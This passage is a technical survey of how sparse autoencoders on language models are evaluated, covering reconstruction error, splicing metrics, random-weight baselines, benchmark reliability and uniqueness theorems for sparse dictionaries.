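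Even with PC1 removed, only 44 to 68% of all latents had a match, so massive activations don't explain most of the disagreement between seeds. The effect on the top 50 depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced each active value in GPT-2 with another positive value of the same latent instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 had a match even in the standard SAEs. They used fairly small SAEs, with four latents per dimension and 5 million training tokens, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

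### What the error contains

The error h − ĥ is a vector that may contain information the SAE failed to capture. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested whether a linear map could predict this error from the original activation. They fitted the map on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others, using Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. The map explained about half of the variance in the error vector, although this ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the error's size better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length.

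A linearly predictable error suggests that the dictionary lacks some features. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, the error contains that feature's whole contribution. A linear map can extract this contribution from the activation if the feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the others. Shrinkage could also make the error predictable, but it can't be the main explanation. An error from shrinkage points the same way as the activation, and the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation.

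The part of an SAE's error that a linear map cannot predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, may be harder to remove. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, wider dictionaries reduced the linear part, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause.

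To test whether the two parts differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The nonlinear part was slightly harder to reconstruct, with an FVU of about 0.59 against 0.54, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. This fits the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, but the differences are modest. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

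Later work identifies two reasons why SAEs leave some of this error. The first is that a general-purpose dictionary has to cover many subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with SAEs specialised in clinical text. The specialised SAEs had smaller errors, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable. They had apparently learned features the general SAEs missed, although some nonlinear error remained.

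The second reason is that massive activations use up nearly all the latents an SAE can activate on a token. Delisle and Tan found that, on tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for three models used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions that partly overlapped PC1, leaving almost none to represent anything else about the token.

The SAE's error also matters when researchers try to explain a behaviour in terms of latents. Shi and colleagues describe how Marks and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. Circuits of about 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, but the analysis kept the SAE's errors as unexplained parts. Removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

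### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

To measure faithfulness to the model's output, researchers replace the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, run the later layers as usual, and compare the resulting predictions with those of the unmodified model.

One comparison uses cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Because a given increase in loss is hard to interpret, researchers often rescale it:

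loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_intact).

L_ablated is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros or some other uninformative value. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.7, the spliced model 3.0 and the ablated model 10. The loss recovered is then (10 − 3.0) / (10 − 2.7) = 0.96.

This score looks high partly because the baseline is poor. Its loss of 10 is close to the loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which is ln 50,000, or about 10.8. With a gentler ablation that gave a loss of 5, the same SAE would score (5 − 3.0) / (5 − 2.7) = 0.87. Two loss-recovered scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model, layer and kind of ablation.

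An alternative measure is the training compute a model would need to reach the spliced loss. The same damage looks far worse on this measure, because language models improve slowly as compute increases. Suppose loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute, so that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. A model with a loss of 3.0 would need only (2.7 / 3.0)²⁰, or 12%, of the compute of one with a loss of 2.7. In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that when they spliced reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

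The scores of 0.96 and 12% describe the same 0.3 increase in loss. The 0.96 is relative to the damage from destroying a layer, and the 12% is relative to the gains from training on a larger scale. The 12% is more relevant for explaining what distinguishes a strong model from a weaker one. But it requires a scaling law for the model, and it doesn't show that the spliced model behaves like a smaller one, because the two could have the same average loss and fail on different texts.

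Cross-entropy also ignores how the model divides probability among the wrong tokens. Suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model swaps the last two. The cross-entropy is unchanged, so the loss recovered is a perfect 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does register the swap:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)].

Here p and q are the intact and spliced models' probabilities, and the sum is over all possible next tokens t. In this example D is 0.3 ln 4, or about 0.42. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* gives a version on the same scale as loss recovered, 1 − D(p ‖ q) / D(p ‖ q_ablated), where q_ablated is the ablated model's probabilities. Like loss recovered, this version depends on the choice of ablation.

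An SAE can improve a model's next-token predictions while reproducing its activations and output less faithfully. With the SAE design in *ScopeSAE* (2026), the spliced model predicted the next token better than the intact model did. But its KL divergence from the intact model was more than four times that obtained with a TopK SAE, and the normalised squared error of the reconstruction was 0.24, against 0.13 for the TopK SAE. *ScopeSAE* attributes the better predictions to the removal of parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. Even if that is correct, the reconstruction has changed the behaviour of the model that researchers wanted to explain.

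Explained variance is a poor guide to any of these output measures. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely affected explained variance but generally improved the spliced model's loss. Their SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance at nearly every layer, but splicing them into the residual stream damaged the model's output markedly more at layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that at a fixed sparsity, explained variance rose with model size while the reconstructions preserved behaviour less well.

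### Errors of equal size and unequal effect

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors in GPT-2 Small changed the model's predictions much more than random errors of the same length did. This was worrying because it suggested that SAEs systematically lose the parts of an activation that most affect the model's predictions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the finding but questioned the comparison with random errors. A random error is equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary far more along some directions than others. The model may be less sensitive to directions along which its activations vary little. Heimersheim and Mendel had already tried a more realistic baseline, moving each activation towards another one. But this also subtracts part of the original activation, which is unusually damaging, and an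 SAE error need not do that.

Lee and Heimersheim instead moved each activation along the difference between two unrelated activations. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a combination of feature directions. They also tried differences between artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones. Both generally changed the predictions by an amount much closer to that of an SAE error, and at layer 6 the artificial differences and the SAE errors had nearly the same effect. Results at other layers varied considerably. Engels and colleagues write that the discrepancy disappears with a better baseline, a stronger claim than these results support.

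SAE errors therefore no longer seem unusually harmful, at least in some layers of GPT-2. But the experiments still show that two errors of the same length can have very different effects on the output, and MSE does not measure this difference.

### Training on the output

One response is to train the SAE on what the model does with its reconstructions. Braun and colleagues introduced such end-to-end SAEs in 2024. The language model's weights stay fixed, but gradients pass through its later layers back to the SAE. The basic version minimises

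D(p ‖ q) + λS(z),

where S is the sparsity penalty. It can therefore ignore any part of the activation that doesn't affect the predictions. As Lee and Heimersheim note, the resulting SAEs generally have a large squared error but a low KL divergence.

The risk is that the reconstruction reaches the right prediction by a different route through the later layers. Braun and colleagues therefore proposed a second version that also penalises differences in the later activations:

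D(p ‖ q) + λS(z) + β Σ ‖h_j − ĥ_j‖².

Here h_j is the activation at a later layer j in the intact model, ĥ_j is the activation there after splicing, and β sets the weight of this term. Training now favors an SAE that keeps both the later activations and the model's output close to the originals.

Lee and Heimersheim did not find that end-to-end training favours directions to which the model is sensitive, although in principle it should. They pushed GPT-2's activations along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive on the text. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the basic end-to-end version's directions changed the predictions least, and the second version's had no more effect than an ordinary SAE's. They suspect that the basic version's directions are spread too evenly through the space. They add that comparing designs at the same L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve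 more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents.

Full end-to-end training may also be unnecessary. In 2025, Karvonen found that briefly fine-tuning an SAE on KL divergence and MSE together gave much of the benefit with less compute. But no version of the output objective can measure whether a latent corresponds to something the model represents. A latent that memorises a common input, like the one in Olah's toy model, could score perfectly on the training text.

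### Preserving what a probe can read

Researchers often want to know what information an activation contains, whether or not it affects the next token. A common test is to fit a linear probe, or readout, that predicts some property from the activation. Suppose each activation encodes a noun's number (singular or plural) along one axis and a verb's tense (past or present) along another, each as +1 or −1. An SAE with one active latent per token can keep only one of these. One SAE might keep number and lose tense, while another does the reverse. Both have a squared error of 1 and an L0 of 1, so neither MSE nor L0 distinguishes them.

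Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a stricter version of this point. Two reconstructions can have the same squared error, the same sparsity and the same average effect on readouts, yet each can be better than the other for some property. The proof concerns ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Let X be a matrix with one activation per row for n tokens, and let y list the values of some property for those tokens. The ridge probe's predictions are K_X y, where

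K_X = X(XᵀX + nρI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and ρ is the strength of the penalty. If X̂ contains the reconstructions, the readout's distortion is ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖². Deshpande adds this distortion, averaged over many random choices of y, to the usual reconstruction error. In the work's title, "decoder" means a probe of this kind, not the decoder of the SAE.

The reconstruction error is still necessary. If every activation were rotated in the same way, the probe could adjust its weights and make all the same predictions. But the rotation could ruin the language model's output, because the weights in its later layers are fixed.

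Deshpande tested the method on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with three pairs of SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. The SAEs in each pair started from the same weights and trained on the same tokens. The new objective reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6 to 11.4% and slightly lowered the reconstruction error. It clearly helped on 67 to 69% of random targets and clearly hurt on 9 to 10%.

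Better readouts did not generally improve faithfulness. On ordinary text, the KL divergence from the intact model fell by 1 to 3%. But when the model had to identify the indirect object of a sentence, it was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new SAEs than with the standard ones. In one pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, small sets of latents were also slightly worse at identifying known concepts. Preserving information for a new probe, preserving the model's own behaviour and concentrating a concept in a few latents are separate goals.

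### Certifying the result

All of these measures come from a finite sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, add a statistical guarantee to the splice test. They first run the SAE on calibration text and record every latent that appears among the 64 largest on some token. They then build a proxy model that uses reconstructions from this pool of latents only. The intact model's average loss on new text, R(M), satisfies

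R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη.

Here ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the intact and spliced models, and η is the probability that a new sequence needs a latent from outside the pool. The largest possible difference in loss, Δ, is finite because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix all predictions with a uniform guess. Estimating these quantities from N held-out sequences adds a margin that shrinks as N grows. An SAE passes if the bound is lower than the loss of guessing uniformly among all tokens.

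At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms were 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049 bits per token, for a total of 7.17. A uniform guess has a loss of 16.97 bits, so the SAE passes easily with enough data. The SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 fail however much data is used, because their terms already add up to more than 16.97.

To find out why, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed the effect of splicing from layer to layer. The early-layer SAEs were less accurate, and later layers amplified their errors. Some of the inaccuracy may come from the test, which limited every SAE to 64 active latents even if it had been trained with a different rule. GPT-2 Small showed much less variation between layers.

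Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Measuring the intact model's loss directly already gives a tighter bound on it, so the useful information is mainly in ε. If splicing raises the loss on almost every sequence, R(proxy) is approximately R(M) + ε, and the bound approaches R(M) + 2ε when the pool covers nearly all new text. The intact Llama model had a loss of 5.29 bits, so with enough data an SAE could pass even if splicing it in raised the loss by up to (16.97 − 5.29) / 2, or about 5.8 bits per token. The SAE at layer 20 passed, although the spliced model's most likely next token matched the intact model's only 36% of the time.

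## Whether good scores show that features belong to the trained model

A common argument holds that if an SAE reconstructs activations well and its latents have clear descriptions, it has found the features the model learned. This follows only if an SAE that missed those features would score worse. Researchers can check this by running the same tests on untrained models and on SAEs with random parts.

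### How automated interpretation works

SAEs have too many latents for people to describe by hand, so language models do it. One model, the explainer, reads texts on which a latent fires strongly and writes a short description. A second model, the judge, uses the description to predict which new texts activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula used in SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests:

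score = (number of texts where ŷ = y) / M.

Here M is the number of test texts, y is 1 if the latent fires on a text and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the judge's prediction.

The score depends heavily on the choice of texts. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. About 90% of random 1,000-token samples would contain neither, so a judge that always predicted "inactive" would usually get a perfect score. If half the test texts activate the latent, split evenly between the two subjects, a description that mentions only Socrates still scores 0.75. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues found that scores fell significantly when they tested descriptions only on random fragments, without the strongest activations,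 though SAE latents still beat the alternatives.

Even a perfect score means only that someone can predict when the latent fires. A latent that fires on the word "small" is easy to predict whether or not the model uses that information.

### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions that had learned little or nothing. The first had the weights from before training. The second had every weight matrix replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and the third was the same but kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model with the embedding replaced by a new random vector each time a token occurred, which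 removed any consistent link between tokens and activations.

For 100 latents per SAE, a judge saw texts with some tokens marked and decided whether the marks showed where the latent fired. Heap and colleagues scored these judgments by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5, which is chance level. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random models. The gap in interpretation scores between trained and random models was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M.

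A random network can produce interpretable latents because it preserves structure in its input. Suppose the token embeddings are sparse sums, x = Dz. Multiplying them by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients but new directions. An SAE could therefore recover features of the text from an untrained network. Experiments with small random networks suggest that these networks may also make activations sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

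In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the similar scores probably came from latents that fire on a single token, which are the easiest to describe. Bricken and colleagues had tried random weights in 2023 and found many single-token latents, but couldn't make much sense of the rest. The latents that Heap and colleagues print as examples from random models fit this argument, because they fire on words or word pieces such as "small", "tasks" and "Stark".

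Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is one token's share of the latent's total activation. The entropy is 0 for a latent that activates on a single token and ln 8, or about 2.1, for one spread evenly over eight tokens. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but not in random ones. High-entropy latents tended to have poor descriptions in random models, but some had good descriptions in trained models. A high average score is therefore no evidence of learned features, but a latent that responds predictably to many different words is harder to explain without them.

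### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes the opposite control, in which the model is fully trained but part of the SAE stays random. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
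| Decoder directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder vectors random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns show how accurately a classifier can identify a concept, such as a person's profession, from the best one or five latents. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, changes latents to alter one fact while preserving others. For example, after an edit the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

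The paper concludes that random baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The SAE in the second row, for example, comes close to the fully trained SAE on automated interpretation (0.88 against 0.90) and on editing, but falls well behind on probing. Across three model layers, two SAE designs and several kinds of random part, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. At the other two layers, editing scores were 0.51 to 0.53 for trained SAEs and 0.48 to 0.52 for the baselines. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, so the editing test could hardly have separated them at those layers.

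The baselines are also less random than they sound. Automated interpretation depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder controls, and the encoder is fully trained in the second and third rows. When the encoder vectors were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. In the second row, each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that maximum from 0.6 to 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score only to 0.64.

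These results show that an SAE can get respectable scores without accurate decoder directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents them as a criticism of the tests, and the results don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

### Artificial data with known features

Artificial activations allow a direct check because their true features are known. In a second experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, some of the 3,200 features were far more common than others, as in real text. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

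The features in SynthSAEBench, the larger artificial dataset that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built, also differ in frequency. Many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only when its general parent does, and specific features with the same parent exclude one another. The benchmark scores both the directions of latents and when they fire. For firing, it uses F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present):

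F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best SAEs reached about 0.88. These were Matryoshka SAEs, although they reconstructed activations relatively poorly. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision.

Every feature in this dataset is a direction by construction, so nonlinear features can't explain the errors. Some of the errors may occur because the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this realistic because SAEs on language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

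### Reading a feature and writing it

A latent can have the right direction and still fail to detect its feature, because the decoder sets the direction while the encoder determines when the latent fires. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested direction and detection separately on a toy network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. Before running the two tests, Bal matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity.

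1. Reading: present the feature alone and check whether the latent fires. Set the latent to zero and compare the fall in that feature's output with the average change in the other outputs.
2. Writing: present inputs without the feature, force the latent to a fixed value with the appropriate sign, and compare the rise in the feature's output with the other changes.

Monitoring a model for a feature requires reading, and steering it requires writing.

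In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a match with a similarity of at least 0.9, but two of the matched latents, both with similarities above 0.999, never fired in 500 presentations of their feature. One of these latents was the closest match for both feature 1 and feature 8, which pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. It fired every time feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, because an SAE's latents cannot take negative values. When Bal forced it to a negative value, feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs, so the latent could produce feature 8 even though it could not detect it.

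Much of this problem comes from ignoring the sign of the cosine similarity. A signed comparison would not have matched that latent to feature 8. Bal also tested only the closest latent, so another latent pointing the opposite way might have detected the feature. In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of 18 matched latents never fired. The much higher figure in the abstract, "up to 77%", comes from an earlier run in which 17 of all 22 closest latents never fired. Bal reports only one of those 17 as passing the 0.9 threshold.

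Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published GPT-2 Small SAE, estimating each concept's direction from prompts with and without it. Only seven of these directions had a similarity above 0.5 with a latent, and one of those seven latents never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often matched latents fail in real models. The audit does show that a close geometric match doesn't prove that a latent detects its feature, although most matched latents in the toy network passed both tests.

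### Giving dominant latents more weight

An average interpretation score usually counts every latent equally, although some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation, |zᵢ| / Σ|zⱼ|. Across the SAEs they evaluated, the ten latents that fired most often had a median combined share of 7.8%, and in some SAEs their share exceeded 30%.

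Suppose 990 latents score 0.9 and the ten dominant ones score 0.6. The ordinary average is 0.897. If the ten account for 30% of activation, the average weighted by dominance is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. Zhang and Wang found that, across hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable and more redundant, meaning their decoder directions more often nearly matched another latent's. In GPT-2 Small, dominance tended to be higher in sparser SAEs in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary size. A lower L0 may therefore partly reflect greater reliance on a few broad latents.

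Zhang and Wang propose more broadly that latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units", in which no two latents represent the same concept, every concept has a latent, each latent represents one concept, no latent is dead, and few are active at once. "Atomic" here means that an explanation treats the unit as a single item, even if it could be divided further. A set could meet all five criteria without being the one the model uses, and Zhang and Wang note that causal use needs separate evidence. Their results show that an unweighted average can't be relied on to judge the latents that matter most in an explanation.

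### Controlling false discoveries

When researchers search thousands of latents for one related to some property, a few will look related by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents, but carry no extra information about the property. A classifier receives both versions, and each latent gets the statistic

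Wᵢ = |βᵢ| − |β̃ᵢ|,

where βᵢ is the classifier's weight on the latent and β̃ᵢ its weight on the copy. For an irrelevant latent, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W ≤ −t therefore estimates how many of those with W ≥ t are false discoveries. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of a Pythia-70M SAE and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents. If its assumptions hold, at most 10% of such selections should be false on average. One assumption is doubtful. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if latent values were Gaussian, but most latents are zero on most inputs.

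Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. A latent for dates could be a genuine feature of the model but unrelated to sentiment. The test can also reject a latent because other latents duplicate its information. Because the test compares latents with labels, it can't establish that the model uses the 129 selected latents.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

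Similar scores for trained and partly random SAEs could also mean that the tests are too insensitive to tell them apart. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran each of six SAEBench tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE. For automated interpretation, two single runs had to differ by 0.016 before the difference was reliable. For probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035, but a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 reduced it to 0.004.

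Two tests performed much worse. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. When it removed 50 latents, the average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083. Spurious Correlation Removal measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier. Scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer when the tests removed 500 latents. On artificial data, better SAEs scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal when it removed many latents. Chanin recommends using neither test.

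Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were the newer probing test with one latent, the same test with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. On several of the remaining measures, a different version scored best with each seed. SAEBench can therefore detect large differences between designs, but a small improvement in a single run is weak evidence of better features.

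### Comparison with linear probes

If SAEs isolate the model's features, their latents might help detect concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested this under four difficult conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, classifiers based on SAEs did worse than logistic regression directly on the activations.

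This undermines the case for using SAEs as a detection tool when labels are available. It is weaker evidence about the features themselves, because a human concept may not match a single feature of the model. Chanin's example is the letter L, which a model might represent with separate features for upper and lower case.

That explanation does not apply to SynthSAEBench, where each probe's target is exactly one true feature. Logistic regression on the artificial activations reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAEs. The activations therefore held enough information for a linear readout to detect the features almost perfectly, and the SAEs failed to extract all of it. The comparison still favours the probes, because they learned from the correct labels and had a threshold tuned separately for each feature. For an SAE latent, any value above zero counted as a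 detection.

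## When a sparse decomposition is mathematically unique

A uniqueness theorem might establish that an SAE has found the network's own features, which benchmark scores can't do. If a set of activations has only one sufficiently sparse decomposition, any SAE that finds it must have found the right one. Several such theorems exist, but they apply to a language model only if its activations meet their premises.

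### Unique codes and unique dictionaries

When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, some nontrivial combination of the directions sums to zero, so every activation has infinitely many codes, as in the first section's example. Limiting the number of active directions can leave only one code.

Each activation can have a unique code in a given dictionary even when the data don't determine the dictionary. The three directions 120 degrees apart, from the first section, divide the plane into three wedges. Every point lies in one wedge, so it has exactly one description with at most two active directions and no negative weights. But if we rotate all three directions by 40 degrees, they still describe every point exactly in the same way. Activations that fill the plane therefore fit both dictionaries equally well. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on three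 rays. Three directions can describe each of these activations with one active direction only if they point along the rays, so the data then determine the dictionary.

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to the order and scale of its directions. Data cannot determine the order or scale because the reconstruction stays the same when the latents are renumbered, or when a direction is doubled and its latent's values are halved.

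### The spark condition

The best-known result, from *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011), assumes that the true dictionary A meets the spark condition. The condition is that if Af = Af′, and the codes f and f′ each have at most k nonzero entries, then f = f′.

This holds exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. If some 2k directions were dependent, a combination of them would sum to zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side would give two codes for one activation. The 120-degree directions meet the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because a1 + a2 = −a3. A space of d dimensions holds at most d independent directions, so k can't exceed d/2. For a residual stream with 768 dimensions, the limit is 384, well above the L0 of most SAEs.

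The case k = 2 shows why the condition helps. Each pair of features spans a plane, so the activations lie on a collection of planes through the origin. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 along the direction of feature 1. It meets the plane of features 3 and 4 only at the origin, because those four directions are independent. The lines where planes meet are therefore the feature directions, and any other dictionary that produces the same planes must have features along the same lines.

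Let C(M, k) be the number of ways to choose k features from M. Hillar and Sommer prove that there is a set of

N = k × C(M, k)²

sparse codes with the following property. If a dictionary meets the spark condition, the activations it produces from these codes have only one k-sparse decomposition into M directions, up to order and scale. The proof gives each set of k features k × C(M, k) codes, any k of which are independent. A rival dictionary also has only C(M, k) sets of k directions, so at least k of those activations must share one rival set. These activations span the whole space of the original set, so the rival set spans the same space. Intersecting such spaces then isolates the single directions, as with the planes.

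Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the theorem to TopK SAEs. They call the N codes a witness set. Two TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if three conditions hold:

1. Each code has at most k active latents, which TopK guarantees.
2. The reconstruction error is zero, or nearly so, on data that include the witness set.
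3. Decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code.

The third condition implies the spark condition. If Af = Af′, the encoder receives the same input in both cases and can return only one code, so f and f′ must be equal.

However, a standard TopK encoder can't meet the third condition exactly when k is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions, for the same reason that there is an amortisation gap, as O'Neill and colleagues found. Song and colleagues require only an approximate round trip in practice, but the theorem doesn't specify how close it must be.

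The spark condition doesn't depend on the encoder. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies it. However, there is no known efficient way to check whether a particular large dictionary does, because the problem is NP-hard.

### How much data the theorems require

Song and colleagues tested the theory on artificial activations with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. There are C(16, 3) = 560 combinations of active features, so the witness set has 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes. The TopK SAE still recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000 samples, about 5% of that number.

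This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a number of samples that is sufficient but not necessary. The number is large because the guarantee is strong, requiring one set of codes, fixed in advance, to work for every dictionary that meets the spark condition. Other theorems prove uniqueness with far less data.

| Guarantee | Samples for 16 features, 3 active |
|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer: one fixed set of codes for all dictionaries | 940,800 |
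| Hillar and Sommer: random combinations and strengths, 95% probability of uniqueness | 44,800 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar: selected combinations, with noise allowed | 17,936 |
| Hillar and Sommer: four random codes for each combination | 2,240 |

The toy test resembles the second row and has slightly more samples than that row's guarantee requires. In the third row, only 16 of the 560 combinations need to occur, each with 1,121 codes. The combinations are sufficient for Garfinkle and Hillar's proof if each feature is the only one shared by all the combinations that contain it. Their theorem also holds with noise, and the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to the noise.

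None of these sample sizes is attainable for a real SAE, because each is a multiple of the number of possible combinations of active latents. With 16,384 latents and 32 active at a time, there are about 10⁹⁹ combinations. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability under other assumptions, including nearly perpendicular directions and a cap on the number of features in each data point. Its conditions imply that there must be at least as many data points as features, which is a far lower minimum but not sufficient on its own. It also covers the case where the number of features is unknown by identifying the smallest set that fits.

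### Tests with known features

To score recovery, Song and colleagues pair each learned direction with a different true one, choosing the pairing with the highest total absolute cosine similarity, and report the average. In the toy test, the TopK SAE scored 0.97. A standard SAE, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, scored 0.63, down from 0.72 earlier in training. Because the test has only 8 dimensions, even a random dictionary would score roughly 0.6, so by the end the standard SAE had recovered very little.

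Exact sparsity may not fully explain the gap. The artificial features took both positive and negative values. ReLU can't output negative values, but the TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proofs keeps the sign. If the TopK encoder in the experiment also did, the standard SAE had a harder task because it needed two latents for each feature. In a similar test in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), allowing negative values alone raised the average similarity between TopK dictionaries trained in different runs from 0.61 to 0.94.

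The toy SAE also had exactly as many latents as there were features. Song and colleagues next trained TopK SAEs that were too large or too small, with 8 features active at a time.

| True features | Latents | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The oversized SAE found nearly all the features, but its runs agreed less well with one another. Song and colleagues explain that it learns several good approximations of each feature, and different runs learn different ones. The two columns also average over different latents, since the comparison with the truth uses only the best 80 matches, while the comparison between runs uses all 160 latents. If 80 latents matched across runs at 0.95 and the other 80 at 0.59, the average would be 0.77. Runs can therefore agree poorly even when they recover the features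 well. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows for extra latents, but its guarantee shrinks as they are added and disappears when the dictionary is twice the correct size, so here too recovery exceeded what the theorem guarantees.

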